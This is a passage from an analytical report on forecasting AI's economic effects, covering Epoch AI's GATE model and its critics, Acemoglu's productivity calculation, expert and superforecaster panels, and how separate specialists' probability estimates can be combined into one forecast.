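- ρ (rho) is Davidson's measure of how far tasks can stand in for one another, applied here to the whole economy. It is always negative, so tasks that only people can do hold back the rest.

This last effect, which economists call a Baumol effect, is the main brake on growth in GATE. The default for ρ is −0.65, from published estimates for the whole economy. Suppose AI goes from doing no work to supplying unlimited work on a share f of tasks, and people move to the other tasks. Then W grows by a factor of (1/(1−f))^2.54, a version of the limit that Davidson used for research tasks. Most of the gain comes late, since W is 5.8 times as large with half of all tasks automated and about 345 times as large with 90% automated.

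Because A is constant in GATE, AI raises output only by adding labour. The model leaves out AI discoveries, in medicine or materials for example, that would make everyone more productive. Epoch AI says this omission may make GATE's projected growth too low.

The loop closes with a decision about how to use the output. GATE assigns it to a "social planner", an imaginary ruler who divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into hardware and software. The planner maximises the value of everyone's consumption over time:

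∫ e^(−(β−g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1−η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, g is population growth, and β (beta) is how much value consumption loses for each year it is delayed, 5% by default. The parameter η (eta), 1.45 by default, sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. More output leaves more to invest. The planner also knows the whole automation curve in advance, so it invests heavily before AI has produced anything, because automation will eventually make the investment worthwhile.

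### The default results

Epoch AI reports that in the default simulation, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level in early 2025, and growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. In the runs that Potlogea and Ho describe, growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. It passes 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, once AI can do 50% to 70%. Making ρ much more negative usually doesn't prevent an acceleration.

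Epoch AI built three optional add-ons to make these results less extreme. One reduces the planner's expected return on research, as if companies could keep only part of its benefits. Another makes the planner unsure how much AI will ever automate, and a third prevents workers from changing tasks. With all three switched on, when AI can do 40% of tasks, growth is still 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation.

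Potlogea and Ho think 23% economic growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. So do the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who host the podcast in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* and started from odds of about one in a thousand. Epoch AI says in its guide to GATE that the model's results are conditional forecasts, not Epoch AI's own, and that the numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best plan.

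GATE's investment result can already be checked. For 2025, its default planner spends $25 trillion on AI, while Epoch AI's starting figure for actual spending on compute is $200 billion a year. An add-on in which companies keep only part of the benefits of their research barely changes the planner's initial investment, so it doesn't explain the gap. Adding a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks lowers that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho count the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but grant that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems stronger, since no investor has the planner's advance knowledge. Because the economy never made the enormous early investment, GATE's results are no reason to expect the growth that would have followed from it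 by 2027.

### What the reviewers said

Ben Golub, an economist, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, reviewed GATE for Epoch AI. In his review, which Epoch AI published, Golub called GATE an impressive achievement and recommended publication after revisions. He singled out its different treatment of hardware and software, which to his knowledge nobody had modelled before.

Golub's main concern was that ρ is fixed. AI that handles routine work may at first make experienced professionals more valuable, and later replace or supervise them. A single constant can't represent that change, and Golub suspected that many of the qualitative predictions might not hold once it is taken into account. Even if ρ is constant, its value matters a lot. Unlimited AI work on half of all tasks multiplies W by 2.3 if ρ is −5 and by 64 if ρ is −0.2, the two ends of the range Epoch AI allows. In its list of limitations,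 Epoch AI agrees that the real relationship is more complex and likely to change over time.

Benzell and Fradkin make the related objection that GATE applies the same ρ to every pair of tasks. This means it assumes that trimming hedges substitutes for driving a bus as well as any task substitutes for any other. Fradkin concedes that macroeconomists routinely do this.

Golub also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other distortions, because the companies that control AI research don't receive all of its benefits or suffer all of its harms. He doubted that society necessarily does too little AI research. Epoch AI's research add-on covers only the benefits, so it can't represent a world that invests too much in AI research.

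Greenblatt's review, Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, makes the opposite criticism, that GATE is too conservative. Its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how money from automation pays for new chip factories, but that it made "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions, including how AI gets better at research as it grows and whether AI could speed up factory construction. He also thought GATE in effect ignores superhuman performance. He spent about three hours on the review and skipped or skimmed some sections.

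The software equation supports his point about research. Its only inputs are money and the current level of efficiency, so a brilliant AI researcher doesn't speed up software progress beyond what the budget buys. In Davidson's and Kwa's models, by contrast, automating research tasks speeds up research directly. Epoch AI defends using total spending as simpler than tracking human and AI researchers separately, and says users can adjust λ.

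Potlogea and Ho answered critics of both kinds in June 2025, without naming the reviewers. They acknowledged that GATE has no delays in adopting AI, no robots and no market power, and that software can't improve explosively in the model unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. Because the complaints point in both directions, they concluded that anyone who is nearly certain of explosive growth, or nearly certain against it, is probably overconfident. That conclusion is reasonable, but the opposing errors may not cancel out. If Greenblatt is right about software and the sceptics are right about adoption, AI could improve much faster than in GATE while the economy responds much more slowly.

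### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu's calculation has no planner and no compute. It estimates the gain in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital:

Productivity gain ≈ share exposed × share of that worth automating × average cost saving

The critical essay *contra acemoglu on ai* traces the first two inputs to Eloundou and colleagues, who estimate that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and Svanberg and colleagues, who estimate that automation is cost-effective for 23% of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the April 2024 draft estimated a total gain of 0.71% over ten years, which implies an average saving of about 15%.

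0.20 × 0.23 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, whereas US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to less than 0.55% for the decade. His GDP estimate is higher than his productivity estimate because firms add capital when it becomes more productive.

The formula is easy to rerun with other inputs. The Marginal Revolution post treats a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year as plausible, ten times what Acemoglu found. Reaching it requires no extreme assumption. If 40% of tasks are exposed, automation is profitable for 60% of those, and the cost saving is 30%, the gain is 7.2% over a decade. Each input is only about double Acemoglu's, or slightly more, but the increases multiply.

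Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with its own estimates of exposure and savings. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Acemoglu's 20% refers to tasks, not jobs, so forecasters who agree about what AI can do may still enter different numbers for exposure.

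The essay's larger complaint is that the formula leaves out the most important effects. It covers savings on existing work, but not new kinds of work or faster science. Acemoglu does discuss new tasks, but he leaves them out of his headline figure. As *contra acemoglu on ai* recounts, he estimates, partly from studies of social media, that manipulative uses of AI might add 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72%. The essay finds no evidence that harms from AI would resemble those of social media, or that bad new tasks would outweigh good ones.

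### Why small effects add up and large ones don't

Acemoglu can multiply an activity's share of GDP by its cost savings because of Hulten's theorem. If an activity that makes up 5% of GDP becomes 10% cheaper, the theorem implies that the economy can produce about 0.5% more with the same labour and capital. The saving frees 0.5% of the economy's resources, and in well-functioning markets those resources earn about as much as before wherever they are used next. An economist can therefore add up the effects of many small improvements without tracing how each one spreads through the economy.

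A large improvement frees enough resources to change the value of everything else, so the shares used in the multiplication no longer hold. For the smaller improvement Acemoglu assumes, his rule and GATE's formula for W give nearly the same result. If 4.6% of tasks become about 15% cheaper, his rule gives a gain of 0.71% and the formula gives 0.75%, provided workers can change tasks. The table shows what happens if AI instead does a share of tasks at no cost and without limit.

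| Share of tasks AI does for free | Total work, by multiplying | Total work, by GATE's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | × 1.05 | × 1.14 |
| 30% | × 1.3 | × 2.5 |
| 50% | × 1.5 | × 5.8 |
| 90% | × 1.9 | × 345 |

Multiplying gives too low an estimate here because it ignores what people can achieve once they all work on the remaining tasks. But another way of extending the theorem gives too high an estimate. Suppose output per worker rises a thousandfold in 30% of tasks. If each 1% improvement kept adding 0.3% to the total, W would grow 7.9-fold. GATE's formula gives 2.3-fold, because those tasks shrink from 30% of the value of all work to less than 3%. A forecaster can't determine from the theorem alone whether an estimate will be too high or too low.

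### Inputs or structure?

Differences in inputs can explain a tenfold gap between two users of Acemoglu's formula, but not the gap between his result and GATE's. Even if AI could do every task, automation were always profitable and the work cost nothing, his formula would give a gain of 100%, or about 7% a year over ten years. To reach 23%, a model must also include growth in the labour force or the capital stock, and GATE includes both.

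GATE's extra growth comes mostly from a share of automated tasks that keeps rising. If its formula allowed only Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks to be automated, unlimited free AI work would raise W just once, by about 13%. Acemoglu treats that share as fixed, while GATE calculates it from compute and assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task.

| | Acemoglu | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | Fixed at 4.6% for the decade | Starts at 10%, rises with compute to 100% |
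| Effect on a task | About 15% cheaper | AI can supply many times the human workforce |
| Investment in AI | Not modelled | Chosen by a planner who knows what will happen |
| New kinds of work | Discussed, left out of the total | Left out |
| Faster research outside AI | Left out | Left out |

The curve that links compute to automation therefore matters most in the comparison, but little evidence supports it. Benzell calls the conversion of computing resources into automated jobs the essential question, and finds hardly any justification for the shape of GATE's curve. He also wondered where the initial 10% came from. Epoch AI inferred it partly from the share of world output spent on computing in the 2000s, and partly from Acemoglu's own earlier work with Pascual Restrepo, which estimated how far automation had changed the content of work between 1987 and 2017. Epoch AI says it has only weak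 evidence for the slope of the curve.

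## Who supplies each component, and are specialists better at their own?

Modellers chose most of the numbers in these models much as GATE's initial 10% was chosen. They read what was available, adjusted it by judgement and perhaps asked a colleague. This is a weakness only if a specialist would have supplied a better number, and so far there is little evidence that specialists forecast their own field better than other careful forecasters do.

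### Where the numbers came from

| Component | Who supplied it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress in Bio Anchors | Cotra | One main paper, adjusted by judgement |
| The brain's computing power, for Bio Anchors | Joseph Carlsmith | A separate report |
| Compute, timelines and takeoff in *AI 2027* | Separate authors | A supplement on each |
| How much extra text a human judge needs, in the Direct Approach | Epoch AI's staff | An internal poll |
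| Compute for full automation in GATE | Cotra, by way of Epoch AI | A rough central value from Bio Anchors |
| All eight parameters in Kwa's model | Kwa | Other models and asking around |

None of these models gave each component to a separate panel and questioned the panels by a formal procedure. The internal poll comes closest, but its respondents worked for the organisation building the model.

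*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints Cotra's explanation of how she estimated the rate of algorithmic progress, the component she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who took six leading image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it performed as well as the 2012 model, AlexNet. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and across all six models the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Cotra knew of one other paper that measured algorithmic progress systematically, but she did not examine it in detail. A colleague who knew its results told her they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then assumed a slower rate than either source suggested, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. She wrote that there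 was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust.

Halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain a year. Cotra's adjustment lowered this to about 1.3-fold, and the later estimate is 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment explains only about 30% of the shortfall, and the rest was already in the measurement. According to the essay, matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, and methods advance much faster on hard tasks at the frontier. So a panel of specialists relying on the same paper in 2020 might have made most of the same error. A member who knew that progress on an old benchmark is a poor guide to progress at the frontier would have helped.

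Bio Anchors used a separate author's estimate of the brain's computing power, but Cotra still had to choose the factor of ten between a brain and a transformative model. A specialist's report can leave the modeller with this kind of judgement because a neuroscientific quantity is rarely the one used in the formula.

The AI Futures Project has divided its forecasting work in two ways. For *AI 2027*, different authors wrote the supplements on compute, timelines and takeoff. Sarma and colleagues list four authors for the later AI Futures Model: Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner. Kokotajlo and Lifland each run the model with their own parameter values, so readers get two complete forecasts and can see where the two men differ, but neither man leaves a parameter to whoever knows it best.

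Kwa's note for METR records one disagreement with his educated guesses, about how much effective compute has to grow for AI to go from automating half of AI research to automating 73% of it. Kwa's range starts at a factor of about 4.5, while his colleague David Rein would start it at about 8. Kwa kept his own range in the forecast, although his dates depend heavily on this parameter. He also suggests asking employees of AI companies how much AI speeds up their work. Their answers would replace the guess about how much research AI has already automated, which they can observe.

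Because some models borrow from others, there are fewer independent sources than there appear to be. Davidson's model and GATE both use Cotra's training requirements, so if all three models agreed on a date, their agreement would partly reflect one person's judgement about brains and evolution.

### Panels that come closest

Organisers of formal forecasting exercises about AI have put the same questions to everyone instead of assigning each part to those who know it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which studies how to get better predictions from people, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on world politics. The tournament's 172 questions ranged from pandemics to nuclear war, and some concerned inputs that compute-based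 models need.

*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares those answers with Epoch AI's assumptions (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation). Epoch AI assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' range was about 6% to 11%, and the experts' about 6% to 20%. The expert range pools AI specialists with experts in other fields and in existential risk generally, because so few AI specialists answered these questions. The tournament supplied formally elicited numbers for several components, but they are weak evidence of what people who know AI budgets would have forecast.

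The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more specialists. It launched publicly in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and surveys them roughly every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, collected answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. These groups are large enough to serve as separate panels for separate components, but every group received the whole questionnaire. LEAP also tracks how opinions change. In the wave that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes, members again answered a question from the summer of 2025, along with new ones on AGI and METR's time horizon.

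To answer a conditional question, a forecaster gives the probability of an outcome if some event happens and again if it doesn't. The difference measures how much her answer to one part of the forecast depends on the answer to another.

In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute used this idea to investigate a disagreement about AI risk. Its 22 participants were specialists who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others, mainly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions, resolvable by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates the most. These questions show a modeller which components are worth forecasting carefully, though with 22 participants the project was closer to a structured conversation than to a survey.

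### Growth forecasts under three levels of AI

The 2026 study by Karger and colleagues uses conditional questions to study the link between AI capability and the economy. The final sample has 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and the survey took eight hours on average. The organisers had contacted 4,866 experts, fewer than 3% of whom are in the final sample. Of the economists, 43 work on growth and technological change and 24 on AI, while only two came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who took part were younger and less published than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and region.

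Respondents first gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
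- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can assist in any home or factory.

The instructions stressed that the scenarios describe AI capability, not adoption, which regulation or social norms might delay. Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Respondents then forecast annual US GDP growth, first with all their uncertainty about AI included, then assuming each scenario had come true. The first row of the table gives each group's average probability, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, and the growth figures below it are medians. The AI experts combine the company staff and policy researchers.

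| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Growth 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks, no group's median comes near the 30% growth that counts as explosive. Economists attributed this mainly to slow diffusion, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. They were far from certain. Their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth in 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario were 1% and 7%.

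The study collected growth forecasts and the probabilities of each AI scenario separately, so a reader can combine one group's forecasts with another's probabilities. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 are 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighting these by the economists' own probabilities gives about 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. Using the superforecasters' probabilities instead gives 2.4%, so for this forecast it hardly matters which group supplies the capability component.

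Karger and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a more formal analysis. For growth in 2025–2029, differences between economists about what happens within a scenario account for 16.1% of the total variance, and differences about which scenario will occur account for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. But this result depends partly on the economists being right about growth. They expect so little extra growth from rapid AI that its probability can't matter much. With their figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from the moderate to the rapid scenario adds 0.07 points to expected growth. If rapid AI instead led to the 23% growth that GATE gives for 2027, the same change would add two points, and the capability forecast would matter a great deal.

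Respondents may also be answering different questions. Each scenario combines programming, research and robotics, so two economists who both imagine rapid progress may be assuming different AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues concede that some of the apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about capability. They think the effect is small, since most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The problem is worse for later dates, because the scenarios end in 2030 and anyone who forecasts growth for 2045–2049 must also guess what AI does in the intervening fifteen years. The survey doesn't record that guess separately.

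The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn answers towards past growth rates. Any elicitation that gives respondents background material carries this risk.

### Specialists against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the same was true when experts forecast questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few people and questions, specialists could still have a modest advantage that the test missed.

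Some familiarity with the subject or with forecasting clearly helps, because educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual experts and superforecasters both did worse than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, for a component such as the yearly growth of compute, a specialist should have to show that she can forecast it more accurately than a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

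Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups. This suggests that a modeller gains more by asking many people than by finding the right kind of person. Most of the components in the table above, however, came from one person or a few.

The AI questions look more favourable to specialists. Four of them concerned a competition-mathematics benchmark (MATH), a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU), a reading-comprehension test (QuALITY) and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups thought the actual results unlikely, but experts gave them an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which experts had considered 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%.

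However, AI progressed faster than expected in all four cases, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Anyone generally more optimistic about AI would have scored better on all four, whether or not they understood the field. The climate questions show that optimism can also make forecasts worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

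In both fields, the specialists expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports the same tendency on unresolved questions, where AI specialists expected somewhat earlier dates for several capabilities and gave higher odds of very large GDP growth. Perhaps people who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to work on it. If so, when a modular forecast takes each component from enthusiasts for that component, their optimism will add up in the combined answer.

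### Knowing a field and forecasting it

The organisers chose the specialists for their knowledge of a subject and the superforecasters for their skill at turning knowledge into probabilities, so comparing the two groups does not separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of skill. Equal scores could mean that subject knowledge does not help, or that it helps about as much as forecasting skill, in which case somebody with both would beat either group. The tournament also encouraged participants to persuade one another, so the superforecasters may have done well partly by listening to the specialists.

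Organisers seem able to measure forecasting skill separately from subject expertise. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* estimates it from people's earlier results in forecasting competitions, allowing for how long before the outcome they made each forecast. When people have few past results, psychological measures such as intelligence tests help to predict who will be accurate. As results accumulate, past accuracy becomes the better predictor. An organiser who wants good component forecasts should therefore look at track records as well as job titles, though few specialists in chips or growth theory have had reason to build a forecasting record.

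Comparing specialists' forecasts inside and outside their own field isolates the value of field knowledge more cleanly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected both kinds for his Expert Political Judgment project. *Long range subjective probability* argues that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did in this project, which people often cite as proof that experts can't predict. The paper returns to questions that Tetlock's forecasters answered in 1988 and 1997 about whether national borders and countries' nuclear status would change, some of which could not be fully scored until 2022. Borders and nuclear status change slowly and for known reasons, which makes them easier to forecast over long periods. AI capabilities have changed much faster, so even a clear advantage for specialists on borders would not necessarily carry over to AI.

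LEAP could supply the missing comparison for AI, because its computer scientists and economists answer the same questions. As outcomes arrive, the Institute can check whether each group is more accurate on its own subject than on the other's. But short-term accuracy may not settle the longer-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100.

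It is unclear who the specialists are on the economic effects of very capable AI. Economists know how earlier technologies spread, while AI experts know more about what the systems can do, and no country has yet been through the rapid scenario. For that scenario, the economists forecast 3.5% annual growth, which would double the American economy in 20 years, and the AI experts forecast 5.3%, which would double it in about 13. We may never learn which group was right, because these forecasts can be scored only if the rapid scenario happens, and the economists gave it a 14% chance.

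## How can separate specialists' answers be combined into one forecast?

The example at the start of the report adds 0.52 orders of magnitude a year from compute to 0.48 from algorithms, so a gap of six orders of magnitude closes in about six years. But specialists usually have a range in mind rather than a single number. To combine two ranges, a modeller also needs the correlation between the two components, which neither specialist provides by answering a question about her own.

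### Adding two uncertain growth rates

Suppose the compute specialist keeps 0.52 as her central estimate and gives it a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.16. If her uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), she thinks there is about a 68% chance that the true value lies within 0.16 of 0.52, which means growth of 2.3-fold to 4.8-fold a year. The algorithms specialist gives 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives a range of 1.9-fold to 4.8-fold. Both are unsure about the average rate over the whole period, so good years can't be expected to cancel out bad ones.

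The central estimate for the total is still 1.0. Its spread depends on three terms:

Var(C + A) = Var(C) + Var(A) + 2 × Cov(C, A)

Cov(C, A) = r × SD(C) × SD(A)

C and A are the growth rates of compute and algorithms. Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD). Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rates tend to miss their central estimates in the same direction. It depends on the correlation r, a number between −1 and +1. The table shows how the time needed to close the gap changes with r when both specialists' answers stay the same.

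| Correlation | SD of total growth | 90% range for the crossing time | Chance it takes over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 0.32 | 3.9 to 12.8 years | 11% |
| 0 | 0.26 | 4.2 to 10.4 years | 6% |
| −0.6 | 0.16 | 4.7 to 8.2 years | under 1% |

The median is six years in every row, so a reader who looks only at the median won't notice how the rows differ. A positive correlation is plausible if a chip shortage also slows the experiments that improve algorithms, and a negative one if laboratories that can't buy chips work harder on efficiency. A chip analyst could describe her own range perfectly without knowing which is true. Asking ten more chip analysts the same question wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover the correlation.

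All three ranges stretch further above six years than below it because slow growth delays the crossing by more years than fast growth brings it forward. If total growth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, the crossing takes 12 or 4 years, for an average of 8. A modeller who gives the next module only the average growth rate, 1.0, gets 6 years. Discarding uncertainty when passing results between modules, as the early RODOS system did, can therefore shift the answer as well as make it look too precise.

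### Random draws and conditional questions

A Monte Carlo simulation, the method most timeline models use, can combine the two ranges whatever their shape, and it can include ceilings and delays that would defeat a formula. The 5th and 95th percentiles of its results give the 90% range. To give the two rates a correlation of 0.6, the program draws two independent random numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and uses one of them twice:

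C = 0.52 + 0.16 × z₁

A = 0.48 + 0.20 × (0.6 × z₁ + 0.8 × z₂)

If z₁ is −1 and z₂ is 0, compute and algorithms each grow by only 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, and the crossing takes 8.3 years. If the algorithms rate had stayed at 0.48, the crossing would have taken 7.1 years.

Somebody still has to choose the 0.6 correlation. A modeller who enters separate ranges and draws from each one independently has in effect chosen zero. Davidson added some dependence, but only by excluding impossible pairs of values. Choosing every correlation separately soon becomes impractical. Kwa's eight parameters form 28 pairs, and the 33 in the AI Futures Model form 528. Correlations chosen pair by pair can also be inconsistent. If one quantity moves closely with two others, those two can't move strongly in opposite directions.

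Conditional elicitation gets the same information from questions that a specialist can answer. The organiser asks the algorithms specialist how fast she would expect algorithms to improve if compute grew by 0.36, 0.52 or 0.68 orders of magnitude a year. Suppose she says 0.36, 0.48 and 0.60, each with a standard deviation of 0.16. The organiser can combine her answers with the compute specialist's range to calculate an overall standard deviation of 0.20 for algorithms and a correlation of 0.6 between the two growth rates. This method doesn't require anyone to estimate the correlation directly or the compute specialist to revise the compute forecast.

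The organiser of an AI forecast would have to tell the algorithms specialist why compute is growing slowly, though. If investors have lost interest in AI, laboratories would probably hire fewer researchers too, but if a government has restricted chip sales, they might hire more. Barons and Shenvi (2022), in *Where the Bee Sucks*, deal with this problem in a model of policies to help British pollinators. To test a policy that cuts pesticide use, they fix pesticide use at "low" and update only the variables it affects. If they treated low use as an observation, their software would also revise its estimates of whatever normally determines pesticide use, which the policy doesn't change.

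### What the panels have to agree on

Conditional questions work well with two components, but with nine or twenty the organiser also has to decide which panel should condition on what. Smith and colleagues developed a general theory of this, and call a system that follows it an integrating decision support system. It is designed to compare policies, so it outputs an expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A forecast is a special case, because if an outcome scores 1 when the gap closes by 2035 and 0 otherwise, the expected utility is the probability that it closes by then.

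The theory imagines a single person who adopts each panel's beliefs about that panel's own subject and reasons consistently from them. Such a person could exist under the conditions below. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith, 2017) lists four things the panels need to agree on before anyone gives a number.

- **The policies under consideration.** For a forecast, these become background assumptions, such as whether export controls stay in place.
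- **How to value outcomes.** For a forecast, this is the exact question, including its definition of transformative AI.
- **The variables, and which of them depend directly on which.**
- **Who is expert about what.** Everyone has to accept the designated panel's beliefs about its subject as their own.

The agreement about dependence is easier to reach because it is only qualitative. Panels can agree that algorithmic progress depends on compute and leave the algorithms panel to estimate how strongly. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (Barons, Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) recommends that if participants strongly disagree about whether a dependence exists, the analysts should initially assume that it does, unless the consensus is that it would be weak. They can then test whether including it changes the results.

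Each panel's output also has to match the input the next panel needs. Barons and colleagues note that when the two don't quite match, the analysts may have to build a small model to translate between them. AI forecasters would run into this problem immediately. A chip panel might forecast the world's stock of computing capacity, while the next panel needs the compute used in the largest training run, which has grown faster than the total stock.

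For AI, the agreement about expertise may be the hardest to reach, since economists and AI experts both have some claim to be the specialists on growth under rapid AI progress. An organiser could let one group defer to the other, or put both on one panel and ask for a joint answer. The theory does not cover how a panel should resolve disagreements among its own members. Leonelli and colleagues also require the participants to act as a single coherent unit, which would be hard for specialists employed by competing AI companies.

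### When the answers are sufficient

Smith and colleagues call a system adequate if the modeller combining the answers can calculate an unambiguous result from what the panels provide. Whether it is adequate depends on the question. To forecast the average growth of effective compute, the modeller needs only the two central estimates, 0.52 and 0.48, whatever the correlation. But to calculate a 90% range for the crossing time, she needs the joint distribution of the two quantities, which their separate ranges don't determine.

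In an example from Smith and colleagues, one panel judges how likely a food is to be contaminated, and another judges how likely the quality checks are to miss contamination. If the second panel gives only an overall failure rate, nobody can calculate how often contaminated food reaches the public, because the checks may work better or worse on contaminated batches. The second panel has to give separate probabilities for contaminated and clean batches. If 10% of batches are contaminated and the checks fail on 20% of those, 2% of all batches reach the public contaminated.

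The resulting error can be large. In another version of the example, the panels have data on 100 items. Fifty were contaminated and fifty had inadequate checks, but only five had both problems. One panel sees only the contamination results and the other only the results on the checks, and each correctly reports 50%. Multiplying these figures as if they were independent gives a 25% chance that the public is exposed, five times the correct figure of about 5%.

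Leonelli and colleagues show that when a system is adequate, the expected utility is usually a polynomial in a few summaries from each panel, such as means and variances. Even a panel with an enormous simulation can then pass on just a handful of numbers, which algebra software combines almost instantly. The crossing time isn't a polynomial, because its formula divides by the total growth rate, so the AI panels would generally have to supply full distributions or random draws. A modeller could avoid this by asking instead how many orders of magnitude of effective compute the world will gain by 2035. The answer is a sum, so its average and spread can be calculated from means, variances and the covariance.

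Panels must also be able to explain their numbers. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that decision-makers reject a system's advice if it comes without reasons, even when the advice is accurate. In their design, anyone who doubts a figure can ask the responsible panel for its data, model and reasoning.

### When each panel can work alone

Panels keep learning after they submit their answers. Ideally, the compute panel could update its forecast without consulting anyone, and the combined forecast would still match what one consistent person with all the evidence would conclude. Smith and colleagues prove that this holds for an adequate system if four conditions are met.

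- The shared evidence, together with each panel's own evidence about its own subject, covers all the relevant evidence that the system admits. They call such a system delegable.
- What a panel learns about its own component carries no information about the others. The system is then separately informed.
- No panel has relied on evidence that another panel would want to use for its own component. The system is then cutting.
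- Given what everybody knows, the uncertain quantities that belong to different panels are independent. The system is then commonly separated.

These conditions apply to the unknown quantities inside each panel's model, and they allow the outcomes to be related. In the example with conditional questions, algorithmic growth depends on compute growth. The algorithms panel estimates the strength of that dependence (each extra order of magnitude of compute growth adds 0.75 to algorithmic growth), while the compute panel estimates how fast compute grows. The panels can work separately if knowing one of these numbers wouldn't help them estimate the other. This is a much weaker assumption than that the two growth rates are independent.

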